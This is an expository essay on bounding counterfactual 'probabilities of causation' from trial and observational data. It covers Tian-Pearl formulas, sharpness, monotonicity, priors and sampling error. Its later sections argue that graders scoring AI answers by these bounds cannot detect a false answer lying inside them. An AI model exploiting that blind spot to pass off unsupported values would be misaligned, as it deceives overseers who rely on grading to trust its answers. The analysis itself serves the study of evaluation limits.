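# Undetectable error and manipulation inside the bounds on counterfactual answers

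## Counterfactual questions and why their answers can only be bounded

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in the same case if some condition had been different, such as whether a smoker would have escaped lung cancer had he never smoked. Doctors, epidemiologists and courts ask such questions when they want to know whether one event caused another. Even plentiful data from a well-run experiment can seldom give the answer as a single number, and usually only narrow it to a range. This matters for AI models because developers train them by grading their answers, and on these questions graders can check an answer only against a range, without knowing the correct number.

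Suppose researchers divide 2,000 patients at random into two groups of 1,000 and give a drug to one group and nothing to the other. Headaches occur in 600 of the treated patients and 400 of the untreated ones. A treated patient who had a headache asks whether the drug caused it. It did only if she would have had no headache without the drug, and nothing in the trial's records shows what would have happened to her without it.

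The trial does answer a related question. Someone still deciding whether to take the drug need only compare a 60% risk with a 40% risk. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) distinguishes this kind of question, about the "effects of causes", from questions about the "causes of effects". In its example, Ann has a headache, and a large trial has shown that 30% of people recover with aspirin and 12% without it. Before she takes the aspirin, those two percentages are all she needs to decide. After she has taken it and recovered, the question is whether the aspirin caused her recovery, and the same trial shows only that the probability that it did is between 0.6 and 1.

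The obstacle is that nobody ever sees the same patient under both conditions. Statisticians describe this with the potential outcomes model, which Jerzy Neyman first formalised in 1923. Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y₁ with the drug and Y₀ without it. Greenland and Robins (2009) explain in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* that exposure only determines which of the two an observer may see. If a patient takes the drug, we can observe her Y₁ but never her Y₀. Withholding the drug the following week would not recover Y₀, because that would be a new case, following a different night's sleep.

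Some statisticians object to defining causal effects through potential outcomes. *Treatment effect* (2026) sets out the criticism that a definition based on inherently unobservable quantities can never be falsified and so violates scientific method. Greenland and Robins reply that earlier criticisms of this kind gave no real example in which the model had misled anyone. Dawid and colleagues consider potential outcomes unnecessary for predicting the effects of a treatment, but they see no current alternative for questions about the causes of an effect. That distinction seems right, because a court that asks whether a drug caused a death is asking about an outcome nobody observed, and changing the notation would not make its question more testable.

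### Four response types and two known sums

A patient has two potential outcomes, each either a headache or no headache, so there are four possible combinations, called response types. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* traces these types to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins.

| Response type | With the drug | Without the drug | Adds to the treated headache rate | Adds to the untreated headache rate |
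|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | headache | no headache | yes | no |
| Protected | no headache | headache | no | yes |
| Affected either way | headache | headache | yes | yes |
| Affected neither way | no headache | no headache | no | no |

Epidemiologists often label the same four types causal, preventive, doomed and immune. A treated patient with a headache is either harmed or affected either way, and nothing about the headache shows which. An untreated patient with a headache is either protected or affected either way. Random assignment gives the two groups the same mix of types, apart from differences due to chance, which shrink as the groups grow. The trial therefore fixes two sums:

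harmed + affected either way = 0.6

protected + affected either way = 0.4

Subtracting one from the other shows that the harmed outnumber the protected by 20% of all patients. This is the drug's average effect, which the trial measures directly. The four shares must also add up to 1. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so the shares are determined only once a value is chosen for one of them. For example, 30% of patients could be harmed, 10% protected, 30% affected either way and 30% affected neither way, or the figures could be 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. Both mixes produce 600 headaches in one group and 400 in the other.

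The difference between such mixes matters in practice. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that raises the average outcome by 0.1. It might help 15% of people and harm 5%, or help 55% and harm 45%. A doctor would be unlikely to prescribe the treatment the same way in both cases, even though the average effect is the same.

Only someone who invents the patients can fill in the missing column. *Exchangeability of Measures of Association Before and After Exposure Status Is Flipped* (Suzuki, Yamamoto and Yamamoto, 2023) does this for a hypothetical cohort whose observed rates are also 0.6 and 0.4. Of the 600 exposed people, 360 developed the outcome. The paper's table of types classes 200 of these as harmed by the exposure and 160 as people who would have developed the outcome with or without it. The chance that exposure caused any one of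 the 360 outcomes is therefore 200/360, or about 0.56. A different split between the two types would have changed that chance but left the same 360 observed cases.

### Three probabilities of causation

The patient's question has a standard formal version. Tian and Pearl (2000) define three quantities in *Probabilities of Causation*, and recent work such as *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) still uses their definitions. X = 1 means the patient took the drug, and X = 0 means they did not. Y = 1 means they had a headache, and Y = 0 means they had none.

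The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred:

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

This is the quantity the patient is asking about, and the one that matters in a lawsuit over an injury. In terms of response types, it is the share of harmed patients among treated patients who had headaches.

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred:

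PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

This question concerns an untreated patient without a headache who wonders what the drug would have done to her. Tian and Pearl note its use in policy, where officials want to know how dangerous an exposure would be to healthy people who have not yet been exposed.

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs with the cause and not without it:

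PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0)

In the headache trial PNS is simply the share of harmed patients.

All three depend on how Y₁ and Y₀ are paired within one person, and Tian and Pearl note that frequency data alone cannot determine any of them, even without confounding. A randomised trial shows how often headaches occur with the drug and how often without it, but not how often the same patient would have had a headache either way.

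The two sums still exclude a good deal, since no share can be negative. For the headache trial they leave these ranges:

| Quantity | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| PNS (share of patients harmed) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| PN | 1/3 | 1 |
| PS | 1/3 | 1 |
| Share of patients protected | 0 | 0.4 |

PN and PS have the same range in this example only because the share of treated patients who had a headache equals the share of untreated patients who had none (both are 60%).

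The trial shows that the probability that the drug caused the patient's headache is at least one third and could be as high as one. These bounds assume that she resembles the other treated patients with headaches and that nothing more is known about her. They also assume a specific alternative to taking the drug. Dawid and colleagues point out that if Ann had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken three, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head. In the headache trial, "without the drug" means no treatment, because the comparison group received none.

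### The identified set and sampling error

A quantity's identified set is the set of all values compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls a quantity partially identified when this set is smaller than the logical range of possibilities but larger than a single point. PN is partially identified in the headache trial because it could have been anything from 0 to 1 before the trial, and its identified set afterwards is every number from 1/3 to 1.

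An identified set looks like a confidence interval but describes a different kind of uncertainty. A confidence interval expresses sampling error, the chance that the patients who happened to enrol differ from patients in general. With 1,000 people in the treated group, the 95% margin around the headache rate of 0.6 is about plus or minus three percentage points. With 100,000 people, it would be about 0.3 points. The identified set, from 1/3 to 1, would not shrink, because it is calculated as if both headache rates were known exactly. In a real trial both kinds of uncertainty are present, so the ends of the range also have some sampling error, and enrolling more patients reduces only that error. Manski credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with first formalising the distinction, in 1949. Koopmans asked what a researcher could conclude from full knowledge of the probability distribution behind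 the observations, and classed whatever remained open as a problem of identification.

A researcher needs another kind of data or a further assumption to narrow the set. Data on the steps between cause and effect can help, though *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) reports that the gain can be modest even under ideal conditions. An assumption can narrow the set much further. If the drug never protects anyone from a headache, the share of protected patients is zero and PN is exactly 1/3. But the trial cannot confirm this assumption, so the exact value is only as credible as the reasons for believing it.

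A more capable AI model faces the same difficulty. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that missing counterfactual outcomes call for new information, either different data or credible assumptions, and they see no sign that current machine learning does better than people at this. Their forecast about the technology is open to dispute, but it is harder to deny that if two mixes of patients yield identical records, no amount of skill in reading those records can distinguish the mixes. A model might bring in pharmacological knowledge that makes one mix more plausible, but that knowledge would then count among the assumptions.

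### Grading an answer by its range

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader (a person or a program) scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the version *ReSyn* (2026) describes, every training question has its own checking program, which returns 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for any other. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this approach is appealing because, for many tasks, it is hard to demonstrate how to reach the right answer but easy to check the final answer. For example, a mathematical answer can be compared with the known result.

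The method needs something to check against, often a reference answer, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes that exact reference answers may be unavailable. Some counterfactual questions do have them. In *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, González and Nori (2024) tested language models on questions about whole numbers from 1 to 400, with divisibility by 3 as the cause and divisibility by 6 as the outcome. Arithmetic determines what would happen to each number under either condition, so they could compute a true PN of 1 and a true PS of 0.5. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4 implied values of 0.984 and 0.505. The grader of the headache question has no such true values to compare with. Laudy proposes simulators, including language models, that could supply both outcomes for every patient, but he concludes that observable data can never validate the probability of causation they produce.

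Human judgement is the usual fallback where no automatic check exists. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as necessary for subjective tasks. But the probability of necessity (PN) is objective, and it depends on missing outcomes that a human judge has not seen either.

In bound-based grading, a grader computes the bounds from the trial's published counts, without knowing anything about the hidden outcomes, and gives full credit to any answer inside them and none to an answer outside. For PN in the headache trial, the score is 1 if the answer lies between 1/3 and 1, and 0 otherwise. Existing software can already compute the bounds, which is the harder part. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) presents a package that takes a table of data, a question about PN, PS or PNS, and a list of assumptions, and returns an interval and a flag for whether that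 interval is the identified set.

If the assumptions hold and the grader has the rates right, the true value lies inside the bounds, so a model that gives it never loses credit under this rule. The rule also catches definite mistakes, such as an answer of 0.2 for PN, which contradicts the trial and scores zero.

Suppose one model answers 0.4 and another answers 0.9. On the first answer, the drug caused about 240 of the 600 headaches in the treated group, and on the second, about 540. A civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities requires a chance above one half, so the patient would lose her case with 0.4 and win it with 0.9. Both models receive full credit, although at least one of them is wrong.

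## How the bounds are computed

Finding the limits of 1/3 and 1 for the headache patient takes only arithmetic. Write h for the share of patients whom the drug harms, which is the PNS. The trial's two sums then determine the other three shares:

- affected either way = 0.6 − h
- protected = 0.4 − (0.6 − h) = h − 0.2
- affected neither way = 1 − 0.6 − (h − 0.2) = 0.6 − h

No share can be negative, so h must be at least 0.2 for the protected share and at most 0.6 for the other two. PNS therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Patients with headaches make up 0.6 of the treated group, so PN is h/0.6, which lies between 1/3 and 1. Dawid and colleagues derive Ann's range in the same way, from a single unknown share that must lie between 0.18 and 0.30.

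This shortcut depends on random assignment. Outside a trial, people choose whether to take a drug, and those who take it may respond differently from those who do not. Tian and Pearl give a method for this harder case.

### Eight unknowns and six equations

The method combines data from a trial with records of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. The mix of types may differ between people who take the drug and people who do not, so there are eight unknown shares instead of four. Each is a share of the whole population, so together they add up to 1.

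| | Harmed | Protected | Affected either way | Affected neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug | h₁ | p₁ | e₁ | n₁ |
| Does not take it | h₀ | p₀ | e₀ | n₀ |

The records outside the trial show how many people fall into each of four visible groups, and each group contains two of the unknowns:

- took the drug, had the outcome: a = h₁ + e₁
- took the drug, no outcome: b = p₁ + n₁
- no drug, had the outcome: c = p₀ + e₀
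- no drug, no outcome: d = h₀ + n₀

The trial adds two more equations. Its treated group shows how common the outcome would be if everyone took the drug (t₁), and its untreated group shows how common it would be if nobody did (t₀):

- t₁ = h₁ + h₀ + e₁ + e₀
- t₀ = p₁ + p₀ + e₁ + e₀

These equations assume that the trial's participants and the people in the records come from the same population. With six equations and eight unknowns, two unknowns remain free, one among the people who take the drug and one among those who do not.

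The three probabilities of causation can be written in terms of the unknowns: PNS is h₁ + h₀, PN is h₁/a (the harmed share of those who took the drug and had the outcome), and PS is h₀/d. The bounds on each probability are the smallest and largest values it can take while all six equations hold and no share falls below zero. Finding them is a linear programme, because the target and the equations contain only sums of the unknowns with fixed weights, and standard software solves it exactly.

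To get general formulas as well as numbers, Tian and Pearl used a program by Alexander Balke that solves such problems symbolically. The program lists the corner points of a companion problem, called the dual. Each corner supplies one candidate for the bound, so the resulting formulas take the largest or smallest entry of a short list. The dual also yields certificates that a grader can use to check the bounds in a model's output.

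### The general formulas

For PN and PS the formulas are:

max{0, (a + c − t₀)/a} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, (1 − t₀ − d)/a}

max{0, (t₁ − a − c)/d} ≤ PS ≤ min{1, (t₁ − a)/d}

Each term is the size of a group of people. In the lower bound on PN, t₀ is the share of the population who would have the outcome without the drug. Of these, c did not take the drug, so the remaining t₀ − c took it and would have had the outcome anyway. Even if all of them are in the share a who took the drug and had the outcome, the drug must have harmed the other a − (t₀ − c). In the upper bound, 1 − t₀ is the share who would be free of the outcome without the drug, and d of these did not take it. The remaining 1 − t₀ − d took the drug and would otherwise have been free of the outcome. Everyone the drug harmed is in this group, so the share harmed is at most 1 − t₀ − d.

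The same reasoning bounds PS, using people who did not take the drug. Of the t₁ people who would have the outcome with the drug, a took it and had the outcome, so the other t₁ − a did not take it. At most c of these t₁ − a people had the outcome anyway, so at least t₁ − a − c did not have the outcome but would have had it with the drug.

The formula for PNS has more terms:

max{0, t₁ − t₀, a + c − t₀, t₁ − a − c} ≤ PNS ≤ min{t₁, 1 − t₀, a + d, t₁ − t₀ + b + c}

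It contains nothing new, however, because PNS is the sum of h₁ and h₀, and the data constrain these two separately. The lower bounds on h₁ and h₀ are each the larger of two numbers, so there are four possible sums, which are the four entries on the left. The upper bounds give the four entries on the right in the same way.

When people take the drug at random, or as if at random, the lower bound on PN simplifies to 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk (the outcome rate with the drug divided by the rate without it). In the headache trial RR is 1.5, so the bound is 1/3. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees a PN above one half. Dawid and colleagues warn that a relative risk below 2 does not show that PN is below one half, because the upper bound may still be 1.

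### A lawsuit with one exact answer and one open one

Tian and Pearl illustrate the formulas with an invented lawsuit. Mr A took a drug to relieve a symptom and died, and his side sues the manufacturer. The manufacturer points to a trial in which 16 per 1,000 treated patients died, slightly more than the 14 per 1,000 untreated patients who died. The plaintiff replies that the trial describes patients in general, whereas Mr A chose the drug himself. The plaintiff then produces records from outside the trial, in which 2 per 1,000 people who chose the drug died, compared with 28 per 1,000 who did not choose it.

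Together with the trial, these records prove that the drug caused the deaths among its users, although on their own they seem to favour the manufacturer because users died far less often than non-users. Consider 2,000 people outside the trial, half of them users. The trial's untreated rate implies that 28 of the 2,000 would die if nobody took the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of these deaths, so no user would have died without the drug. The drug therefore caused both deaths among users, and PN is exactly 1. In the story, users died less often because terminally ill patients avoided the drug.

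PS concerns Mr B, who did not take the drug, survived, and is thinking of starting. The death rate in the trial's treated group (0.016) implies that 32 of the 2,000 people would die if everyone took the drug. Two of those are the users who died, so the other 30 are non-users. Up to 28 of the 30 could be the non-users who died anyway, so between 2 and 30 are among the 972 who survived. Mr B's risk is therefore between 2/972 and 30/972, or about 0.002 and 0.031. Neither the trial's rate nor the death rate among users (0.002) gives his risk, because both describe groups he does not belong to.

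The next table shows what each source contributes.

| Quantity | Records outside the trial only | Trial only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNS | 0 to 0.487 | 0.002 to 0.016 | 0.002 to 0.016 |
| PN | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| PS | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.002 to 0.031 |

Neither the trial nor the records alone give any information about PN or PS for people who chose for themselves. The records add information because people's choices are related to how they respond to the drug. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, point out that if people took the drug independently of their response type, as in a randomised trial, the records would add nothing to the trial's results.

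Under bound-based grading, an AI model's freedom to choose a number depends on the question as well as the data. In this lawsuit, the model has only one acceptable answer for PN, but for PS it can multiply Mr B's risk by fifteen and still receive full credit.

The exact answer is sensitive to small changes in the data, though. Tian and Pearl say that they contrived the numbers and that the result ignores sampling error. If the untreated death rate were 15 per 1,000 instead of 14, the trial would imply 30 deaths without the drug, two of which could be the two users, and PN could be anything from 0 to 1. In a trial with 1,000 untreated patients, the 95% margin around that rate is about 7 per 1,000 either way. At 13 per 1,000, no mix of types would fit, because the trial would imply 26 deaths and the records already contain 28. The programme would then have no solution, and the grader could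 conclude that the two sources do not describe the same population or that chance has distorted one of them.

### What makes bounds sharp

Bounds are valid if the true value cannot lie outside them, so 0 and 1 are valid bounds on any probability. Sharp bounds are valid and as narrow as the data and assumptions permit, because every value between them is compatible with both.

A proof of sharpness has two parts. It shows that no compatible mix of response types goes beyond the proposed end, and then it builds a mix that reaches it. Both ends of the headache range have such a mix:

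| | Harmed | Protected | Affected either way | Affected neither way | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 1/3 |
| High end | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Average of the two | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2/3 |

All three rows produce 600 headaches per 1,000 treated patients and 400 per 1,000 untreated ones. Finding the lowest and highest values is enough, as the third row illustrates, because averaging two mixes that satisfy the equations gives another mix that satisfies them, and changing the weights gives every value in between. A linear programme completes both parts of the proof at once. It searches all compatible mixes, so none can go beyond the optimum it returns, and one of them attains that optimum.

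Sharpness matters because a grader using valid but overly wide bounds accepts answers that the data already rule out. Bounds that are too narrow do more harm, because the grader can then mark a model wrong for giving the true value.

### Causes and outcomes with many values

So far the cause and the outcome have each had two possible values. If a doctor chooses among n treatments and there are n possible outcomes, a response type must specify the outcome under every treatment. There are nⁿ such types, and each may occur among the recipients of any treatment, so the linear programme has nⁿ × n unknowns. That is 8 for two treatments, 81 for three, 15,625 for five and 100 billion for ten.

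The method in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) covers a still wider class of problems. It works with any causal diagram (a drawing of which variables may influence which) whose observed variables have finitely many values. Hidden factors, such as a patient's constitution, may vary continuously, but they can affect the observed variables in only finitely many ways, so the method sorts their values into a finite number of states (32 in one example with three yes-or-no variables). When a diagram contains several independent hidden factors, their probabilities multiply, and the linear programme becomes a polynomial one. Zhang and colleagues prove that its solution gives the narrowest valid bounds.

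Solving a polynomial programme can take exponentially long, so a second method approximates the bounds by drawing random models that fit the data and recording the range of their answers. On 1,000 simulated records, this range matched the known sharp bounds on a probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), 0 to 0.6775. The true value was 0.1867. In a test based on a large stroke trial, with outcomes scored from 0 to 3, the method bounded the average outcome under aspirin alone between 0.44 and 2.32. An older method gave 0.31 to 2.87, and the true figure was 1.34. The approximation approaches the exact bounds as the data grow, but with any finite amount of data its range can be too narrow, and a grader relying on it could mark a correct answer wrong.

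Closed formulas avoid the search. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) derives them for causes and outcomes with any number of values. One of its invented examples has three treatments for high blood pressure, with 900 patients in a trial and 900 who chose their own treatment. The formulas give bounds of 0.509 and 0.588 on the share of patients who would do well on treatment 1, badly on treatment 2 and moderately on treatment 3.

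Anyone who fits the pattern must show the outcome it names for the treatment they chose. Of the 900 patients, 1 chose treatment 1 and did well, 45 chose treatment 2 and did badly, and 483 chose treatment 3 and did moderately, so at most 529 fit the pattern. This gives an upper bound of 0.588. The lower bound comes from counting how many of the 483 must fit the whole pattern. The trial implies that 207 of the 900 would not do well on treatment 1, and 199 of those chose it, so at most 8 are among the 483. The same reasoning shows that at most 17 of the 483 would not do badly on treatment 2. At least 458 people therefore fit the whole pattern, which gives a lower bound of 0.509. An earlier method gave a lower bound of 0.428, which is valid but not sharp. A grader using it would have accepted an answer of 0.45, which falsely implies that the pattern describes a minority of patients.

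Shu and colleagues proved that their formulas are valid in general, but they confirmed sharpness only by computer, for three and four values, and left the rest as a conjecture. In October 2026 Shu and Li proved it for every number of values. They first showed that the linear programme has the same optimum as a much smaller one, which records only whether a person matches each part of the pattern. For the upper bound, they construct a compatible population that reaches it. For the lower bound, they treat the problem as finding the greatest flow through a network, which a classical theorem equates with the narrowest cut. If the pattern names k treatments, there are 2ᵏ cuts to consider, but only k + 2 of them matter. A single theorem now gives sharp bounds on any probability of causation with finitely many values, so a grader with both kinds of data no longer needs an optimiser to find them.

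These formulas use only the two data sources. Further knowledge can be added to the linear programme as constraints. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) does this with data on subgroups and intermediate steps, and *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) does the same for causes and outcomes with many values.

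### Monotonicity

The assumption that the cause never prevents the outcome, which reduced PN to exactly 1/3 in the headache trial, is called monotonicity. It sets the protected share, h − 0.2, to zero, so PNS is exactly 0.2 and PS is exactly 1/3. In the lawsuit, PS falls to 0.002 because higher values were possible only if the drug would have saved some of the non-users who died.

In both cases the single value is the bottom of the old range, and Tian and Pearl show that this holds generally. Assuming that a drug protects no one lowers the estimate of the harm it does, because the trial fixes the difference between the numbers of harmed and protected patients, so every protected patient implies one more harmed patient. The headache patient who sues would therefore lose on the balance of probabilities if the court accepted monotonicity, although the trial alone leaves her case open.

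A trial can refute monotonicity if the outcome is less common with the drug than without it, but no trial can confirm it. In the headache example, both ends of the range fit the same results, and only the low end requires that there be no protected patients. Dawid and colleagues think the assumption may be too strong and prefer to narrow the range with additional data.

Records from outside the trial allow a stricter test. If the drug never prevents headaches, they are most common when everyone takes it and least common when nobody does. When people choose for themselves, the overall rate must lie between the trial's two rates, 40% and 60%. A rate of 70% would mean that some people are protected, or that the trial drew its patients from a different population. A rate of 50% would not rule out protection, since populations with protected members can produce it too. The lawsuit data pass this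 test, because the overall death rate of 15 per 1,000 lies between the trial's rates of 14 and 16, but PS could still be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.031.

Shu and colleagues note that monotonicity usually no longer yields a single number when variables can take more than two values. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) formulates a stronger version of monotonicity that does yield one, because it adds exactly as many independent equations as were missing.

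Monotonicity can also fail when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose that a patient's risk of a headache on a given day is 50% without a drug and 60% with it, and that chance settles the two cases independently. Although the drug raises her risk, there is a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 probability that she would have a headache without it but not with it, which monotonicity rules out. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, prove that the bounds that don't assume monotonicity stay exactly the same for such outcomes. They then replace monotonicity with the weaker condition that the cause never lowers anyone's probability of the outcome, and find that this gives a range whose lower end is the single value obtained under monotonicity.

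In their example, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it, and records from outside the trial are also available. The share who would recover only with the treatment is between 0.28 and 0.44 with no further assumption, between 0.28 and 0.395 under the weaker condition, and exactly 0.28 under full monotonicity. The weaker condition and full monotonicity have the same test against outside records, so a grader cannot use data that pass it to decide whether to accept only 0.28 or any value from 0.28 to 0.395.

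## What a grader cannot see inside the bounds

Sharp bounds already use all the information the data contain about the answer. A short proof shows that if a model gives a false value inside the bounds, a grader running further tests on the same data can catch it only by luck.

### Two populations with the same records

Suppose a model answers 0.4 for PN in the headache trial. That answer is true in population A below and false in population B.

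| | Harmed | Protected | Affected either way | Affected neither way | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 24% | 4% | 36% | 36% | 0.4 |
| Population B | 54% | 34% | 6% | 6% | 0.9 |

In both populations, 60% of people get a headache with the drug and 40% without it. Those two rates are the only features of the population that affect the trial's records, so any set of records is equally probable in A and B.

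A test is a rule, possibly randomized, that accepts or rejects the model's answer based on the records. Both populations produce the same records with the same probabilities, so the test rejects 0.4 equally often in both. If the grader designs the test to reject true answers at most 5% of the time, it will also reject 0.4 at most 5% of the time when 0.4 is false.

The general argument has the same steps. Let v be the model's answer and w the true value, both inside sharp bounds. Because the bounds are sharp, some compatible population has v as its true value, and that population generates data with the same probabilities as the real one. The chance of rejecting v depends only on those probabilities, so:

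P(reject v, when the truth is w) = P(reject v, when the truth is v)

Shu and Li show that compatible populations also fill the whole interval between the sharp bounds when causes and outcomes have many values, so the argument covers those cases too.

The grader's skill makes no difference, because a panel of professors or a stronger AI model that works only from the data still grades by a rule of this kind. Outside knowledge may narrow the bounds, but the proof then applies to the narrower range. A grader who reads the model's working can catch an arithmetic error, but a model that assumes a protected share of 4% will reach 0.4 with correct arithmetic.

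### More data, and other data

The proof holds for every sample size, because populations A and B produce the same records with the same probabilities however many patients enrol.

Another kind of data can separate such populations. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, invent a vaccine trial with 1,500 people in each group, in which 53% of the vaccinated and 48% of the unvaccinated escape the virus. The PNS, the share of people who would escape it only if vaccinated, could be anything from 0.05 to 0.52. Adding records on 1,500 people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated shrinks the range to 0.33 to 0.41. Answers of 0.1 and 0.5 would earn full credit under the first range and zero under the second. But the proof still applies inside the new range, now to the trial and the records together.

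Outside records are not always worth collecting. In Li and Pearl's other example, a car dealer's trial bounds the PNS between 0 and 0.1. They calculate that outside records would raise the lower bound by only 0.01 on average, if every feasible set of records is equally likely, so they advise the dealer not to collect any.

All of this treats the patients as a sample from a larger population. In *Counting Defiers*, Christy and Kowalski (2024) instead study only the people in the experiment, and they find some evidence about where the truth lies inside the bounds. In their example, a doctor picks three of six patients who smoke at random and offers them money to quit. Two of the three quit, as does one of the three without the offer. If the same rates hold for all six patients, four would quit with the offer and two without it, which leaves three possible mixes of patients.

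| Quit only with the offer | Quit only without it | Quit either way | Quit neither way | Random picks that give the observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 of 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 20 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 of 20 |

There are 20 ways to pick three patients out of six, and the observed result occurs in more of those ways under some mixes than others. The third mix, in which the offer would stop two patients from quitting, makes the result most likely. The middle mix makes it least likely, although Christy and Kowalski note that there is a published reason for assuming the midpoint.

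They call this evidence weak, and the example supports them. The best mix is only twice as likely to give the result as the worst. A population in which the offer affects nobody lies outside all three rows, yet it would give the result in 9 of 20 picks, more often than two of them. The evidence also disappears when the question concerns patients in general. If the six are random draws from a larger population, averaging over everyone who might have enrolled leaves a probability that depends only on the two quit rates, so the method doesn't help a grader who asks about "a patient like these."

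### What prior beliefs add

A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution over the possible truths, called a prior, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. This always produces a single best estimate, even for PN, so it may seem to get around the proof.

The calculation shows where the estimate comes from. Describe the truth by two things: the pair of headache rates, q, and the relative position, r, which is how far up its range the true PN lies, from 0 at the lower bound to 1 at the upper. The prior is then p(q) × p(r | q). The probability of the data depends on q alone, so the posterior is:

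p(q | data) × p(r | q)

The data have changed the first factor but not the second. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) makes the general point that there is no "Bayesian free lunch". An analyst who supplies a full prior can always complete the analysis, but for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior. Relative position, r, is such a quantity whenever the analyst's beliefs about it do not depend on the rates. If they do, perhaps because she thinks that drugs with large average effects seldom protect anyone, then learning the rates changes her beliefs about r, but only in the way her prior specified.

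Two analysts both know that the headache rates are 60% and 40%. The first considers every value of PN from 1/3 to 1 equally likely, so he gives a 75% chance that PN exceeds one half. The second doubts that the drug protects many people. Her prior on r has density 4(1 − r)³, which puts most of the weight near the lower bound, so she gives the same claim a 32% chance. Enough data usually brings two analysts into agreement, but this trial could grow to a million patients and these two would still disagree by exactly as much.

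The second analyst can also be confidently wrong. Her narrowest 95% interval for PN runs from 0.33 to 0.68, so if the truth is 0.9, no number of further patients would correct the error. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove that this is typical in large samples, where the Bayesian set of most probable values leaves out parts of the estimated identified set, while a frequentist confidence set extends beyond that set's ends. They recommend reporting the identified set and the prior inside it with the Bayesian result, so that readers can see which part of the conclusion came from the data.

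The first analyst's average is the midpoint, 2/3, because her prior is flat. A third analyst might assume that a person's outcome with the drug is statistically independent of her outcome without it, which sounds just as neutral but gives a PN of 0.6. The midpoint therefore has no special standing. Balke and Pearl (1994) make the same distinction in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, where a prior over the causal mechanisms yields an exact counterfactual probability, while probabilities of observable events alone yield only bounds. A model that answers with one number has in effect added a prior, whether or not it states one, and bound-based grading gives every such prior the same score.

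### How large the hidden error can be

An answer inside the bounds can be wrong by at most its distance to the farther bound. In the headache trial, where 600 treated patients had headaches, this gives the following limits.

| Answer for PN | Largest possible error | Headaches attributed to the drug | Largest possible miscount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 240 | 360 |
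| 2/3 | 0.33 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 540 | 340 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 600 | 400 |

The midpoint has the smallest worst-case error, which helps someone who must name a number and fears a large mistake. That does not make the midpoint more likely to be right, and the advantage depends on how one measures the error. In Tian and Pearl's lawsuit, Mr B's risk of death from starting the drug lies between about 0.002 and 0.031. The midpoint, 0.016, could be eight times too high. An answer of 0.008 is safer for anyone who cares about ratios, because it could be wrong by a factor of at most about four in either direction.

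These limits assume that the grader knows both headache rates exactly. In practice the grader estimates them from 2,000 patients, and the estimated lower bound on PN has a standard error of about 0.03. If the true PN were exactly 1/3, the estimated lower bound would be above it in about half of all such trials, and a strict grader would mark the true value wrong. The grader therefore needs to accept answers slightly outside the estimated bounds.

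*Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) works out how far to widen an estimated range to allow for sampling error. A researcher who wants the range to contain the true value 95% of the time can widen it less than one who wants it to contain the whole identified set 95% of the time. In a wide range, the true value can be close to only one end, so a sampling error at the other end cannot exclude it. The researcher can therefore accept a 5% risk of error at each end instead of 2.5%, which means extending each end by 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96.

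For a narrow range 1.64 is too small, because the true value may be close to both ends at once. The interval could even come out shorter than the ordinary one for a quantity that the data determine exactly. Imbens and Manski therefore choose the multiplier C to satisfy

Φ(C + width/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where s is the larger of the two standard errors and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. C is 1.96 when the width is zero and falls towards 1.64 as the range widens. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, later noticed that their most general result tacitly requires an unusually precise estimate of the width when the range is very narrow, and he offers a different interval for cases where that fails.

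In the headache trial, the range is more than twenty standard errors wide, so 1.64 is right. The lowest acceptable answer drops from 0.33 to 0.28. The upper end needs no tolerance, because no probability exceeds 1. A model gains another 0.05 of room, including values the observed rates appear to rule out. With 100,000 patients per group, it would gain only about 0.005.

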